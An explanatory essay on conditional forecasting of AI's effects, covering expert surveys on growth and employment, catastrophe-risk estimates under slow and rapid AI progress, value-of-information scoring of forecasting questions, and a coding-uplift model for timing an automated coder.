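A conditional forecast is a probability or quantity that holds if something else happens. It connects stories to probabilities, because a scenario can supply the "if" and forecasters can supply the number. If a set of scenarios covers every possibility without overlapping, the overall probability of an outcome Y is

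P(Y) = P(scenario 1) × P(Y if scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) × P(Y if scenario 2) + …

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, applied this idea to the US economy. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first without conditions and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave a probability for each scenario, which avoids the error in LEAP's first report, where similar scenarios were used.

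The scenarios describe which tasks AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, regardless of how many employers use it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

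The median respondent in every group gave an unconditional forecast of 2.5% economic growth a year, compared with a typical long-run forecast of 1.7% from governments and private forecasters. The experts forecast growth of about 4% a year if AI progress was rapid. After 25 years at these rates, the economy would be about 44% larger with 4% growth than with 2.5%.

The experts also expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 under rapid progress. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. These changes are large but not unprecedented, since that share was also low before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Karger and colleagues cite one model in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, so 4% is a modest forecast for a world where machines outperform people at most tasks.

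### Why experts disagree about the economy

Two people can disagree about growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or because they disagree about what it would do. Consider two invented economists who both expect 2% growth without rapid progress:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Ben | 30% | 9% | 4.1% |
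| Anna with Ben's probability | 30% | 3% | 2.3% |
| Anna with Ben's view of the effects | 10% | 9% | 2.7% |

If Anna came to think rapid progress was three times as likely, her forecast would rise by only 0.2 points, because she doesn't think rapid progress would change much. If she instead adopted Ben's view of the effects, it would rise by 0.6 points. The rest of the gap would close only if she changed her mind about both.

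Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of forecasts according to its sources, to separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI. They found that disagreement about effects is the main reason experts' forecasts for the long-run economy differ. Forecasts also varied more within groups than between them. If these findings are right, more accurate forecasts of when AGI will arrive would do little to settle the disagreement about growth and jobs.

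The result may understate the importance of AI progress, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and some of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists can accept the same description of 2030 and still expect very different AI in 2045. Their forecasts for 2050 will differ partly for that reason, but the method attributes the difference to disagreement about economic effects. Adding descriptions of AI in 2040 would help to separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects.

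### The same risks under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, used slow and rapid scenarios for several kinds of harm. The median experts' forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), were:

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
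| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Without assuming slow or rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

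To get an overall risk from the table, a reader needs probabilities for the scenarios. The economic study put moderate progress at about 47% and rapid progress at 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. LEAP's table has no catastrophe forecast for moderate progress, but it should lie between the other two. The overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × (2% to 10%) + 0.14 × 10% = 3.1% to 6.9%

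This estimate is rough because the probabilities and the risks come from different people, but it shows how news about AI progress should change the total. If the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 30% and the chance of slow progress fell by the same amount, the overall risk would rise by 0.16 × 8, or about 1.3 points.

A forecaster who imagines slow AI progress may also imagine stricter laws or less rivalry between countries, and those could account for some of the fivefold difference in risk between the two scenarios in 2100. The difference therefore doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%. To find out what a policy would do, researchers have to ask about the policy itself. In the economic study, respondents estimated how six proposals would affect growth and employment, both with and without rapid progress.

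Asking only about harm also gives a one-sided picture of a scenario. In the tenth wave, panelists forecast the benefits of rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't yet be eradicated (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

### Finding questions worth asking

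Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to learn whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so they need questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked each for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100.

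Each person then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change this estimate. That chance could depend on an earlier event, so the questions branch into a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

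The "value of information" of a question is how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. If r is the current estimate of the risk, c the chance of a "yes", and r₁ and r₀ the estimates after a "yes" and a "no", one way to calculate it is

value = c(r₁ − r)² + (1 − c)(r₀ − r)²

This is also how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their Brier score on the final question. The highest possible value is r(1 − r), for a question that reveals the final outcome itself. Three invented questions, for a forecaster who puts the risk at 10%, show what makes a question useful:

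| Chance of "yes" | Risk after "yes" | Risk after "no" | Share of the highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.1% |

A forecasting question is a poor one if the event almost certainly won't happen, however alarming it would be, or if neither answer matters much, even when the chance of a "yes" is 50%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

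The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the highest possible value. Another, which scored 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic rights by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A popular question about when machine intelligence would match human intelligence scored only 0.14%. These superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical about AI risk, expected to learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from the arrival of human-level AI.

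The nine-fold advantage is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. The platform questions were the most popular ones, and nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. Only eight people rated most of the questions, often very quickly, and they had to work with tiny probabilities. Experts preferred questions about AI's abilities and whether it was under control, while superforecasters preferred questions about actual harm. Since all the experts were worried and the superforecasters were sceptical, the study can't show whether expertise or prior opinion caused the difference. Until the answers are known, researchers also can't check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

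### From a milestone to a revised forecast

Scenarios, surveys and conditional questions can be parts of one procedure:

1. Fix the milestone and the rule for deciding whether it has happened.
2. Obtain scenarios in which it happens and scenarios in which it doesn't.
3. Extract indicators with dates.
4. Put probabilities on the scenarios and indicators.
5. Revise the probabilities as the indicators resolve.

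The first step is to define the milestone precisely enough to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", then considers what the years up to 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to be likely. A question's exact wording can determine how it resolves. In its ninth wave, LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system for safety reasons. On June 12, 2026, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but they had already been released, so the event didn't count.

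Whether a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2027 is harder to settle, because nobody can observe which workers a company would choose to keep in a hypothetical situation. The organisers could name a panel in advance and accept its majority vote.

The scenarios should come from people who disagree, since a single team may leave out futures it finds implausible. For this milestone, a minimal set has three scenarios: one in which AI speeds up AI research more and more, one in which its help with research levels off, and one in which companies or governments deliberately slow AI down.

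**Extracting dated indicators.** The AI Futures Project uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift needed for an automated coder and D the time in which U − 1 doubles, the wait is

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these estimates, the formula puts the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. It also gives earlier values that anyone with good data could check, such as an uplift of about 3.3 in February 2027. In a scenario where AI's help levels off, the uplift would still be near 2 by then.

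The organisers also have to choose the measurement in advance. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, figures METR thought were too low. Using a starting value of 1.2 instead of 2 in the formula makes the forecast date for the automated coder a year later.

**Adding probabilities.** Surveys, platforms and markets can all contribute here, provided that they answer the same question. In an invented forecast, the indicator is a measured uplift above 3 in February 2027:

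| Scenario | Probability | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 | Chance that uplift is above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research more and more | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| AI's help levels off | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Deliberate slowdown | 20% | 5% | 40% |

The overall chance of the milestone is 0.4 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 35%. A reader who trusts several sources equally can average their probabilities at this stage. There is little reason yet to give much more weight to people with short or long timelines, who did about equally well on the 2025 questions in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

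**Revising.** If uplift is above 3, the chance of the first scenario rises from 40% to 67%, and the chance of the milestone rises to 50%. Otherwise, the first scenario falls to 15% and the milestone to 21%. The calculation assumes that within each scenario, knowing the indicator doesn't change the chance of the milestone. By the formula for the value of information, the question of whether uplift will exceed 3 has about 9% of the highest possible value, which makes it well worth asking.

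### When the evidence surprises the model

Sometimes an observation shows that the model is wrong, so changing the probabilities of its scenarios isn't enough. In November 2026, for example, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's report to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They concluded that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had estimated that real progress overall was only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

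The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is the correct way to update if the model is sound, but a result with a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to doubt it. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters looked for reasons the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion, so February 2027 deserves less confidence than the calculation alone suggests.

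The episode also shows that agreement between methods can prove little. In August the project had used time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue to predict when the automated coder would arrive, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. By November, these people had all moved to much earlier dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

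Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier AGI dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. The shift may well be justified, but the methods aren't fully independent, because surveyed researchers, Metaculus members and the people who build the forecasting models all see the same new AI systems and read many of the same forecasts.

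### Planning with and without probabilities

Policymakers may have to act before anyone resolves these disagreements. Sarma and colleagues recommend that policymakers use AGI forecasts to organise their planning and avoid optimising for a single date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or a terrorist attack on the scale of September 11 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose events that are plausible, would do great damage and require preparation. Governments could plan for AGI in the same way, including the possibility that it arrives within a few years.

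The plans would include triggers for reconsidering them. The RAND review's examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself and the automation of more than half of AI research. Governments could base safety measures on AI's abilities, but wait for changes in the labour market before helping displaced workers. They could then act without first deciding whether LEAP or the AI Futures Project is right.

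The case for insisting on probabilities is that governments can't prepare for everything. Planners who call one scenario plausible and dismiss another are making a rough judgement of probability, but nobody can check that judgement or later score it against what happened. A vivid scenario may then attract more money than a more likely one. Planners need probabilities even when they use triggers, because they have to decide how much a trigger event should change their minds.

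The choice of source often depends on how precise a forecast the decision needs. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 2%. Planners who think the chance is 5% and planners who think it is 40% should both buy it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the threshold is 20%, and the same planners should make opposite choices. They need either a better estimate or a cheaper precaution that keeps the expensive one available until the result of an early indicator is known.
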